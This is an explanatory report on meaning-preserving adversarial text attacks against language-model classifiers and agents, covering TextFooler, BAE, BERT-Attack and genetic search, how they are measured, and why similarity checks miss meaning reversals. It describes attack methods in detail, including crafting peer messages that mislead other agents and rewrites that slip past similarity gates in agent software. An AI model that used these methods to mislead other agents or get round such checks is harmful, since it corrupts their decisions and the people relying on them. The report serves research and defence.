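# Meaning-preserving adversarial text and its use against communicating language-model agents

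## What an adversarial text is

An adversarial text is a passage that someone has altered slightly so that a language model misjudges it, while a human reader would judge it as before. The alteration can be a single word. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review, "Perfect performance by the actor", which a sentiment classifier labels positive with 99% confidence. Changing "Perfect" to "Spotless" preserves the review's meaning, but the same classifier then labels it negative with 100% confidence.

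Researchers call the altered passage an adversarial example, a term borrowed from image recognition. The target model is the one the attacker wants to mislead. Researchers build such texts partly to learn what a model relies on, and partly because some people would have a motive to use them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, give the example of services that recommend products by running sentiment analysis on customer reviews. A seller who can reword reviews to shift the computed sentiment can smear a competitor or promote shoddy goods.

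Most of this research concerns models that sort texts into categories. A newer question is how adversarial texts could affect agents, which are language models that take actions over several steps. An agent calls tools or sends messages, then uses what comes back to choose its next step. When several agents share a job, each also receives peer messages, which are texts from other agents that it uses to decide what to do. Suppose one agent summarises customer reviews and a second orders stock based on the summaries. If a summary's wording misleads the second agent, even though a human buyer would have understood it correctly, the error goes beyond a wrong label and leads to a wrong order.

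### Classifiers and the inference task

A text classifier takes a passage and returns one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative, or one of four news topics. A neural classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each label. The scores add up to 1, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. With two labels, the prediction changes to the wrong one when the correct label's score falls below 0.5. A wrong label can still get a high score, as the "Spotless" review shows.

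The other standard test is the inference task, also known as textual entailment. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked models on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 such pairs derived from image captions. In one pair, the premise describes a child with wet hair holding a beach ball, and the hypothesis is "The child is at the beach." The right answer is neutral, since the child could be in a garden. When the attack changed the hypothesis to "The youngster is at the shore", the target model, BERT, classified it as implied by the premise. Google released BERT in 2018, and researchers have attacked it more than almost any other model.

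### The definition

Write F for the target model, x for the original text and x′ for the altered one. Jin and colleagues count x′ as a valid adversarial example if

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here the function Sim scores how similar two texts are, from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. So the attacker has to change the model's answer while hardly changing the text, as measured by Sim.

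Later work keeps this core and adds limits. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, require that the model assign the correct label y to the original text and a wrong one to the altered text, so that F(x′) ≠ y. Without the first condition, an attack would get credit for errors that the model makes anyway. They also set a maximum share of changed words and a minimum similarity, and they limit the number of queries, or inputs the attacker sends to the target model.

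The formula uses a program's output, Sim, as a proxy for sameness of meaning, with no human reader involved. This proxy can miss changes in meaning. Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025), in *Adversarial natural language processing*, describe word-level attacks as leaving the overall meaning alone, but their example changes "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible". A classifier that moves from positive to negative on that pair is correct. Researchers therefore separately assess validity, which is whether people agree that the correct answer, the meaning and normal grammar have survived, and published attacks often do badly on it.

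Two texts can mean the same thing and still have different correct labels. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Such cases should be rare in sentiment and topic classification, so most attack designers treat preserving the meaning as good enough.

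### Why text differs from images

An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change each pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice. The picture looks the same, so its correct label is the same. Words are discrete, and no word lies one percent of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". The attacker has to substitute a whole word, and anyone who compares the two versions will see the change. Counting the changed words doesn't help much in judging whether the meaning has been preserved. Wang and colleagues note that when two edits change the same number of words, one can preserve the meaning while the other reverses it.

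The one exception is a change to the text's computer encoding, which can be invisible on the screen. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists attacks that insert characters with no visible shape, or swap a letter for one from another alphabet that looks identical. These attacks change how a computer stores the text and have little to do with its wording.

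When readers can see the changes to a text, the attacker needs some substitute for invisibility. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues sort the substitutes into four constraints and illustrate a violation of each with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the one on grammar. Scrambling the letters breaks a limit on how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and is grammatical enough, but a reader would suspect tampering. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's purpose. A plagiarist trying to get past a detection program needs correct grammar. Someone distributing pirated documents can ignore suspicion, because the readers don't mind that other people have handled the file.

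### Characters, words and sentences

Attacks differ in the size of the unit they change. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), an early and influential character-level attack, targeted a news classifier that builds its word vectors from letters. One item reported that the township of Soweto was marking its 100th birthday in a mood of optimism. The classifier labelled it World with 57% confidence, but when "mood" was changed to "mooP", it labelled the item Science/Technology with 95% confidence. A single wrong letter can move a word's vector close to that of an unrelated word. The changes affected people much less, and the median accuracy of paid annotators was 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on altered ones.

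The same method had little success with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only between words with the same part of speech and very similar vectors. With one or two swaps per text, they could mislead a sentiment classifier on 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Reported success rates are far higher for later word-level attacks, partly because they allow more words to change. Word substitution has become the most common approach because a well-chosen synonym leaves no misspelling for a reader or a spelling checker to catch.

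At the sentence level, an attacker can rewrite a passage, which is called a paraphrase attack, or add to it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added sentences because they thought automatic paraphrasing was too unreliable, since most edits to a sentence change its meaning. They targeted models that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. The attack changes the names and key terms in a question, combines the altered question with a made-up answer to form a statement, and has paid workers correct the grammar. For example, it added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean and Champ Bowl XXXIV to a paragraph about the quarterback John Elway and Super Bowl XXXIII. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model then answered Jeff Dean.

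Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, fell from 75% to 36%. Human readers' scores fell from 92.6% to 89.2% when the added sentence was picked at random from the approved ones, and to 79.5% when the attack kept the worst result from several sentences. Jia and Liang attribute much of the further drop to ordinary mistakes, which are bound to appear when the attack keeps the worst of several tries.

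These distracting sentences are adversarial examples, since the correct answer does not change, but they do not preserve meaning, because they add a new claim to the paragraph. The classifier that fails on "Spotless" is oversensitive, because its output changes although the meaning has not. The models that answered "Jeff Dean" have a different weakness, which Jia and Liang call overstability. They treat a sentence that only shares words with the question as if it answered the question. The texts in the rest of this report mostly exploit oversensitivity.

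### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full access to the model's internals (white-box access) can compute gradients, which estimate how much each small change to the input would raise the model's error. HotFlip uses them to estimate which letter swap would raise the error most, with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Without gradients, the attacker would have to test every possible swap on the model.

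An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can delete one word at a time and see how far the score of the correct label falls, say from 0.99 to 0.80, to find which words most affect the prediction. If the model returns only the label, the attacker sees no change until the label flips. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this label-only setting the most restrictive and realistic. They allowed 100 queries per text and tested BERT, related models, and small LLMs (Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3). Query limits matter because many attacks need a large number of queries, which *SEP-Attack* (2026) notes is hard to get in real applications.

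An attacker can also work without access to the target model. Jia and Liang lowered one strong system's F1 score from 80.0 to 46.9 by adding one approved sentence, chosen at random without querying the system. When they queried the system to choose the most damaging sentence, the score fell to 34.2. More often, an attacker without access builds the text against a different model and hopes for transfer, which is success against a model other than the one the text was built on.

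### The four parts of an attack

In *TextAttack*, Morris and colleagues break published attacks into a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method, and they rebuild sixteen attacks from these parts. The "Spotless" review, from Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attack, shows what each part does.

TextFooler's goal is to make the model give any wrong label, which makes it an untargeted attack. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label, but the two are the same when there are only two labels. The transformation swaps a word for one of its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors built to put synonyms close together. The constraints reject a swap if the new word is a different part of speech or if the similarity of the whole sentence drops too low. The search method decides which swaps to try and in what order. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, ranks the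 words by how much the deletion affects the model's score, and works down the ranking until the label flips.

The search is needed because the number of possible texts grows rapidly as more words are changed. A review of 20 words with 50 candidate replacements for each word has 1,000 versions that differ in one word, 475,000 that differ in two and more than 140 million that differ in three. TextFooler needed an average of only 166 queries on film reviews of about that length.

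Separating the parts of an attack also makes comparisons fairer. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for an older attack that used a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and selects variants over many rounds. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under identical constraints, the genetic algorithm did better, which showed that TextFooler's advantage had come from looser constraints.

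### The four usual measures

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test reviews correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 72 of those 90. The attacked accuracy, the share of test items that the model still labels correctly, is then 18%. A lower attacked accuracy means a stronger attack. Some papers instead report the success rate, which here is 72 out of 90, or 80%.

The perturbation percentage is the share of words changed. The "Spotless" review has one word in five changed, so its percentage is 20%. The usual formula compares the texts position by position, so it works for word substitution but makes little sense for a paraphrase, which moves words around. The query count is the number of inputs the attacker sent to the target model. If the 90 attacks took 9,000 queries, the average is 100 per attack.

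For semantic similarity, a sentence encoder, which is a model that turns a sentence into a vector, processes both texts, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If the vectors were (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers per sentence. *A Semantic, Syntactic, And Context-Aware Natural Language Adversarial Example Generator* (Rafiei Asl, Rafiei and colleagues, 2024) reports these same four measures for its generator, SSCAE.

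The results of Jin and colleagues against BERT give an idea of realistic values.

| | One-sentence film reviews | Full-length film reviews | Inference pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 20 | 215 | 8 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 86.0% | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Attacked accuracy | 11.5% | 13.6% | 4.0% |
| Words changed | 16.7% | 6.1% | 18.5% |
| Queries per text | 166 | 1,134 | 60 |
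| Semantic similarity | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.45 |

Much of the difference in similarity scores comes from text length. In the long reviews, the attack changed about 13 words and similarity was still 0.86, while in the inference pairs it changed one or two words and similarity was 0.45. A similarity score therefore means little without the length of the texts. Papers also differ in how they average the share of changed words. Chen and colleagues include only successful attacks, while *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) uses the whole test set.

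The measures also trade off against each other. In their best case, Singh and colleagues cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older attack, BAE, cut it to 27.6%. But their attack changed almost twice as many words as BAE, and its similarity scores were slightly lower.

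## Keeping the meaning with synonyms and sentence similarity

A word-swapping attack may try hundreds of versions of a text, so a program has to reject the ones that change the meaning. "Preserving the meaning" can mean three things: the new words are synonyms of the old ones, the new sentence means the same as the old one, or the correct label stays the same. A program can't look up the correct label of a text it has just made, so attack designers have it check the words and the sentence, and assume that the label is unchanged if both pass.

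### Synonyms, sentences and labels

Replacing a word with a synonym can change what a sentence says. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) includes a news item about a scientist who analysed a poisoned politician's blood, in which an attack replaced "blood" with "lineage". The two words are synonyms when they mean family descent, but here the replacement makes the sentence about the man's ancestors. The correct label stays the same because the item is still world news. The same replacement would change the label in the inference task, because a premise about testing a man's blood doesn't imply a hypothesis about studying his lineage.

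A sentence can also keep its meaning without any synonyms. "The shop is shut on Sundays" and "The shop doesn't open on Sundays" mean the same thing, although "shut" and "open" are antonyms. The correct label can also stay the same when the meanings of the words and the sentence change. For example, "The acting was dreadful" and "The music was dreadful" are both negative. By contrast, swapping "why" for "wherefore" keeps the meaning of the word and the sentence but changes the correct label.

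How much a word swap matters depends on the task. Jin and colleagues give the example of changing "kid" to "girl", which would rarely affect the sentiment of a review. But if the premise is that a kid with a red hat is running, then "a kid is running" follows from it and "a girl is running" does not. A model that changes its answer from implied to neutral is right, so the change should not count as a successful attack.

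### Thesauri and sememes

The most obvious source of substitute words is a thesaurus. WordNet, a lexical database of English, groups a word's synonyms by sense. For "recommend", one group contains "commend" and another contains "urge" and "advocate". In the review "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits and "urge" does not, so an attack should identify the sense before it picks a synonym. PWWS, an attack from 2019, skips this step and pools the synonyms of every sense. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to mislead BERT. Of the 26,600 swaps, about 20% used a synonym from the right sense and 75% used one from a different sense. A program identified the senses, so these figures are approximate, but its errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

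WordNet also lists no synonyms for some words, such as "pie" and most names. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) instead uses sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. HowNet, a database of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words, labels each sense of a word with sememes from a list of about 2,000. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if the two have the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. This gave them about 11 substitutes per word in one-sentence film reviews, compared with about 3 from WordNet. With the same search method, switching from WordNet to sememes raised the attack's success rate against BERT on these reviews from 80.9% to 91.2%.

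The extra substitutes are often not synonyms, because HowNet's labels are too coarse to separate one food from another. For "pie" they include cake and pizza, but also ham, popcorn and more than 50 others. Swapping one food for another may be harmless in a film review, since the review is no more positive if a character breaks a popcorn dish instead of a pie dish, but it could easily change the right answer in the inference task.

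### Why ordinary word vectors put "good" near "bad"

Word vectors can provide substitutes for any word in the vocabulary. The usual methods learn the vectors from large collections of text, on the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. But antonyms also appear in similar contexts. Almost any sentence that contains "good", such as "The food was good", would be just as normal with "bad", so the two words end up with similar vectors.

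*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) shows that a word's nearest neighbours in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, can include its opposites. The nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". The nearest neighbour of "east" is "west". An attack that took its synonyms from these neighbours would often reverse the meaning of the text.

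Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts finished vectors with the help of lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as

d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w)

and then moves the vectors so as to minimise the sum of three penalties:

- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which falls to zero once the vectors are at right angles or further apart
- for each pair of synonyms, d itself, which falls to zero when the vectors point the same way
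- for each pair of words that were close neighbours at the start, any increase in the distance between them

Suppose "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a cosine of 0.7. Their distance is 0.3 and the antonym penalty is 0.7, so the procedure pushes them apart. The neighbour penalty preserves what the original vectors captured about other words. It also spreads the corrections, so when "expensive" moves, "costly" tends to move with it. The procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

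After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity, the rank correlation between GloVe and the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58. An individual annotator's ranking correlates with the group's at 0.78 on average, so the adjusted vectors still fell well short of human judgement. With another set of vectors, counter-fitting corrected the similarity of "sunset" and "sunrise" but not that of "bride" and "groom". Some of the new neighbours are related words that are neither synonyms nor antonyms, such as "London" and "BBC" for "British".

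To measure how much this matters for attacks, Chiang and Lee took words that an attack had changed in news items and looked up each word's 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours in WordNet. On average, about one of the 30 was a synonym, usually for the wrong sense of the word, and none was an antonym. About 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. For "private", in an item about a privately funded space team, the neighbours included "soldier". These figures somewhat understate the number of good substitutes, because WordNet omits some. For example, it doesn't list "great" as a synonym of "good", as Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) note in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*. Counter-fitting mostly solves the antonym problem, but the many remaining candidates need another filter.

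### A genetic search

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built the genetic algorithm that other researchers later compared with TextFooler. Its basic step picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds up to eight counter-fitted neighbours within a set distance. It keeps the four that a language model scores as most likely in context. It then tries each on the target model and inserts the one that most raises that model's confidence in the wrong label.

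The search applies this step 60 times to the original text, which produces 60 variants with one change each. If none misleads the model, the search draws pairs of parents to create a new generation, favouring those that produce higher confidence in the wrong label. It builds each child by taking every word at random from one parent or the other, which can combine useful swaps from both, and then makes one more swap. The best variant passes unchanged into the next generation. The search stops if it has not succeeded after 20 generations.

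The attack targeted small, pre-BERT neural networks. On film reviews it succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. The basic step alone, without breeding, succeeded 52% of the time and changed more words. In one review that complained of terrible acting and a terrible plot, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and making two milder swaps changed the prediction from negative to positive. On inference pairs, where the hypothesis averages only nine words, the attack succeeded 70% of the time.

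This kind of search takes many queries. Twenty generations of 60 variants come to 1,200 texts, and each text needs several queries. Researchers still use it, and Singh and colleagues built their 2026 attack on a genetic algorithm.

### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues released in 2019, replaces the random choice of words with a ranking. For each word w in a text X with correct label Y, it deletes the word, queries the model and computes an importance score:

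I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

Here F_Y is the model's confidence in the correct label. If deleting a word lowers F_Y from 0.99 to 0.80, the word's importance is 0.19. If the deletion also flips the label, the formula adds the rise in the model's confidence in the new label. For example, if "positive" falls from 0.99 to 0.30 and "negative" rises from 0.01 to 0.70, the importance is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.38.

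The attack then removes common function words from the ranking. The list in the released code includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't reverse a sentence by replacing one of these. Starting with the most important word that remains, it does the following:

1. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, with a cosine above 0.7.
2. It drops any candidate with a different part of speech.
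3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares sentence vectors from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Candidates below a similarity threshold drop out.
4. It queries the target model with each version that is left. If any of them flips the label, the attack keeps the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops.
5. If none does, it makes the swap that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

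The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace before the label flips. In a review that called the characters "totally estranged from reality", replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

The released program did not quite match this description. According to the notes to the TextAttack reconstruction, the word-similarity threshold in the code was 0.5, not 0.7, which allows looser synonyms. The sentence-similarity threshold was also nominally 0.5, on a scale that should divide the angle between two vectors by π. On that scale, 0.5 corresponds to a right angle, or a cosine of 0, which would exclude almost nothing. But the code left out the division, so the check was much stricter and accepted angles only up to half a radian (about 29 degrees, or a cosine of 0.878).

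Even so, the finished texts averaged well below 0.878, at 0.65 on short film reviews and 0.45 on inference pairs. One reason is that the attack compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original, so small losses add up. Another is that TextAttack's reconstruction skips the check for texts of fewer than 15 words, and most inference hypotheses are that short.

Jin and colleagues also ran the attack on BERT with single parts removed. The figures are attacked accuracy.

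| | One-sentence film reviews | Inference pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 11.5% | 4.0% |
| Random choice of words instead of the ranking | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| No sentence-similarity check | 6.2% | 3.6% |

The ranking accounts for most of the attack's strength. The sentence check weakens the attack a little but prevents some absurd swaps. For example, TextFooler changed "expressive" faces to "diction" faces without the check and to "affective" faces with it. The check made almost no difference on the inference pairs, as one would expect if it rarely applied.

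TextFooler cut an older type of network's accuracy on long film reviews from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1% of the words. It cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% on news topics and from 97.0% to 6.6% on restaurant and shop reviews. These results made TextFooler a standard point of comparison for later attacks, but they come from tests on the models of 2019. The version of BERT it attacked has 110 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in current language models. Jin and colleagues' judges found most of the altered texts similar in meaning to the originals, though raters in later studies were stricter.

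### Why one changed word barely moves the score

The cosine of two sentence vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A toy encoder that adds up word vectors shows how reversing a sentence's meaning affects the cosine. In this encoder, every neutral word has the vector (1, 0), "good" has (1, 1) and "bad" has (1, −1), so the second number represents approval.

"The food was good" then has the vector (4, 1), and "The food was bad" has (4, −1). Their cosine is

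(4 × 4 + 1 × (−1)) / (√17 × √17) = 15/17 ≈ 0.88

For the same swap in a text of 20 words, the vectors are (20, 1) and (20, −1), and the cosine is 399/401, or 0.995. For n words, the cosine is (n² − 1)/(n² + 1), which gets closer to 1 as the text grows. The swap reverses the verdict every time, but the unchanged words affect the cosine more than the swap does.

Real encoders are more complicated but show the same pattern. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a 44-word sentence announcing that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may not be available" reverses the point, but the edited sentence still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original. The harmless change to "may very well be available" scores lower, at 0.96.

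Long texts get high similarity scores even when they are unrelated. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that, with one encoder, random pairs of online comments had an average cosine of 0.879 when both were under 15 words and 0.970 when both were over 120. Another encoder gave much lower scores on the same collection, but they also rose with length. A threshold chosen for one encoder or text length is therefore unreliable for another.

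TextFooler compares only a window of 15 words around each swap, which reduces how much a long text dilutes the swap's effect on the similarity score. But Chiang and Lee found that the score still doesn't show what kind of swap took place. They replaced up to ten words in news items with right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms, antonyms or random words, and scored the windows with TextFooler's encoder. The scores for antonyms closely followed those for synonyms. Even random common words left the cosine at roughly 0.80 or higher, and attacks often set their thresholds at around 0.85 or lower. TextFooler therefore relies mainly on its counter-fitted word vectors to keep antonyms out. Attacks that take their candidates from a masked language model, which fills in a blank from context, lack that protection.

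A stricter threshold can instead make the text ungrammatical. One revised version of TextFooler requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 between sentences and 0.9 between words. The candidates most likely to pass are other forms of the same word, so it changed "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that an attack with a sentence encoder involves two models, and either can err. Given the premise "Two bearded men sit side by side", the target model correctly classified "Two men are sitting down" as implied. When the hypothesis became "Two women are standing down", the model correctly switched to contradiction. The encoder scored the similarity of the two hypotheses at 0.93, so an attack would have counted the encoder's error as the target model's. Morris searched for such cases by swapping in antonyms and found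 them less than half as often as ordinary adversarial examples. These cases inflate reported success rates but probably don't account for most reported successes.

How well an encoder detects a change in meaning depends heavily on its training data. Chiang and colleagues tested 60 encoders on pairs of sentences that differ by a single edit, such as "boosted" becoming "increased" or "lowered". Encoders trained to match questions with answers were insensitive to negation, which makes sense because "It is not illegal" answers the same question as "It is illegal". Nearly all the encoders trained on paraphrases and inference pairs, where a negated sentence counts as a mismatch, were very sensitive to negation. But encoders trained on more than a billion pairs of every kind, of which only 0.24% were inference pairs, were insensitive to it.

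Software for agents uses the same kind of check. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a program that treats a rewritten instruction as equivalent to the original if their cosine similarity is at least 0.60. The program accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them, which changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, scored 0.96. Reversing an instruction usually takes only a word or two, while a faithful rewrite may replace nearly every word, so a score based on wording tends to be higher for the reversal.

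Frias then compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original. The two best encoders ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, but the result fits Chiang and colleagues' finding that some encoders do detect reversals. Setting a cut-off is still difficult, because the best value shifted with the number of shared words, and no single value worked well for both light edits and full rewrites.

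## Keeping the grammar and fitting the context

A word swap can pass a similarity check and still leave a sentence that nobody would write. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) show in *BAE* that TextFooler changed the review "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". From 2020 on, several attacks instead took their substitutes from language models, which learn what words go together from large amounts of text. The altered texts became much more readable, but the substitutes again included antonyms, which counter-fitted word vectors had kept out.

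### Grammar, fluency and fit

A sentence is grammatical if it obeys the rules for word forms and word order. It is fluent if it also reads like something a practised writer would produce. A word fits its context if it suits the rest of the sentence and the subject of the text. An altered text can meet some of these standards and fail others:

- TextFooler changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical.
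- Morris and colleagues also found "Great character interaction" changed to "Gargantuan character interaction". The grammar is correct, but the phrase is odd.
- Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, quote a film review in which an attack changed "the performances are immaculate" to "the finances are immaculate". The new clause is fluent, but it belongs in a company report.
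- "The food was bad" is grammatical, fluent and at home in a restaurant review, but it is the opposite of "The food was good".

### Checking a swap

The check that needs the least computation compares parts of speech. A program tags each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and the attack rejects a substitute whose tag differs from the original's. This stops "excellence" from replacing "excellent". But the tags are coarse, and "grates" probably got through because a tagger can also label "grating" as a verb.

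Grammar checkers also miss many errors. LanguageTool, a free program with thousands of hand-written rules, is the usual choice. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to an incorrect form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item.

To check fluency, an attack can use a left-to-right language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) uses the standard score for a whole text:

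NLL(x) = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

More predictable text gets a lower score. Dividing the score by the number of words and taking the exponential of the result gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words.

An attack can also compare the probabilities of only the old and new words. Morris rejected a swap if it lowered the word's log-probability by 2.0 or more, making the new word at most about a seventh as likely as the old one. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) limits the drop in log-probability for the whole text, so the words after the swap count too. It measures every swap against the original sentence and allows only one per position, because repeated swaps let the meaning drift.

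These checks sharply reduce the success rate of an attack that gets its candidates from word vectors. In *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added a GPT-2 filter to TextFooler. Its success rate on news items fell from 56.1% to 23.1%, which means that more than half of its successes had depended on words that did not fit.

Fluency checks also don't protect the meaning. One of Morris's test sentences was about a film that might please people who love movies full of pop songs, but that young science fiction fans would hate. He replaced "please" with "displease", "love" with "hate" and "young" with "old". All three swaps passed the GPT-2 check, and the sentence encoder scored the result at 0.92.

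### Filling in a blank

A masked language model can propose words that already fit the context. BERT learned to predict hidden words in a very large collection of text from the words on both sides. Given a sentence with a blank, it assigns a probability to each of the 30,522 words and word pieces in its vocabulary, and the attack takes the most likely ones as candidates.

Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate the advantage of masked models with the sentence "The restaurant service was poor". A list of synonyms for "poor" may include "broke", because the list isn't specific to the sentence. A masked model is more likely to produce "terrible".

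The same method goes wrong when the original word was a compliment. To replace "excellent" in "The service was excellent", an attack hides the word and uses the model to complete "The service was ___". The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Since the blank comes at the end, we assume a left-to-right model would give the same ones.

| Candidate | Probability | Change in log-probability | Passes Morris's limit? | Keeps the meaning? |
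|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent (original) | 0.10 | | | |
| terrible | 0.10 | 0 | yes | no, reverses it |
| slow | 0.04 | −0.9 | yes | no |
| superb | 0.02 | −1.6 | yes | yes |
| eminent | 0.00001 | −9.2 | no | roughly |

All four candidates are adjectives, so the part-of-speech check removes none of them. The fluency check removes "eminent", which a thesaurus might well suggest, but "terrible" passes it more easily than "superb". The words around the blank don't show whether the customer was pleased.

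The attack's next step makes this worse. It picks the remaining candidate that most lowers the target model's confidence in the correct label. In a positive review, "terrible" will lower it far more than "superb". The classifier then correctly switches to negative, but this counts as a successful attack.

Sometimes the context does show which word is right. *oLMpics* (2019) tested masked models on sentences like "He was ___ fast, he was very slow", where the answer must be "not" rather than "very". At least one model chose correctly 75% of the time without training on the task, compared with 50% by chance. But a review often has no such clue near the blank. Masked models are also poor at telling synonyms from antonyms when asked directly. When *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?* (2019) asked for synonyms and then antonyms of words such as "trust", some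 of the same words appeared in both lists.

### BERT-Attack and BAE

Two attacks built on this idea appeared in April 2020. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words much as TextFooler does, but masks each one instead of deleting it. It then uses BERT to generate substitutes for the top-ranked words, with the original word left in the sentence. Li, Ma and colleagues leave it in because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. With the word visible, BERT's output for that position depends on the word as well as its surroundings, so the substitutes tend to be related to it.

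Leaving the words in place also saves time, because one run of BERT gives candidates for every position. BERT-Attack took 16 seconds per long film review, compared with 42 for TextFooler. On these reviews, it cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, using 454 queries per text. It was slightly stronger than TextFooler, changed fewer words and used less than half as many queries. In one review, changing "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend" turned a positive prediction negative.

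BERT-Attack did less well on the short hypotheses of the inference task, where it reduced the model's accuracy to 7.4% and was weaker than TextFooler. Li, Ma and colleagues suspect that a very short sentence offers too little context for choosing a good substitute.

BAE hides the word it will replace and takes BERT's 50 most likely predictions for the blank. It drops any that have a different part of speech or that lower the sentence's similarity to the original below 0.8. It can also insert a word by adding a blank to the left or right of an important word and filling it. A film review with "many delights and surprises" became "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which the target model labelled negative.

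Inserting words made BAE much stronger. On one-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 44.1% when BAE only replaced words, to 32.1% when it only inserted them, and to 19.2% when it did both at the same position. TextFooler lowered accuracy to 30.7%. Insertion alone also had the highest similarity scores, but this is weak evidence that it preserved meaning, since every original word was still there.

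Replacement alone was weaker than TextFooler against BERT but usually stronger against older networks. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT is a poor source of words for attacking BERT because both models began as the same network. Li, Zhang and colleagues later made a similar guess when they found that attacks using BERT needed more changes to mislead a BERT classifier than attacks using a related model.

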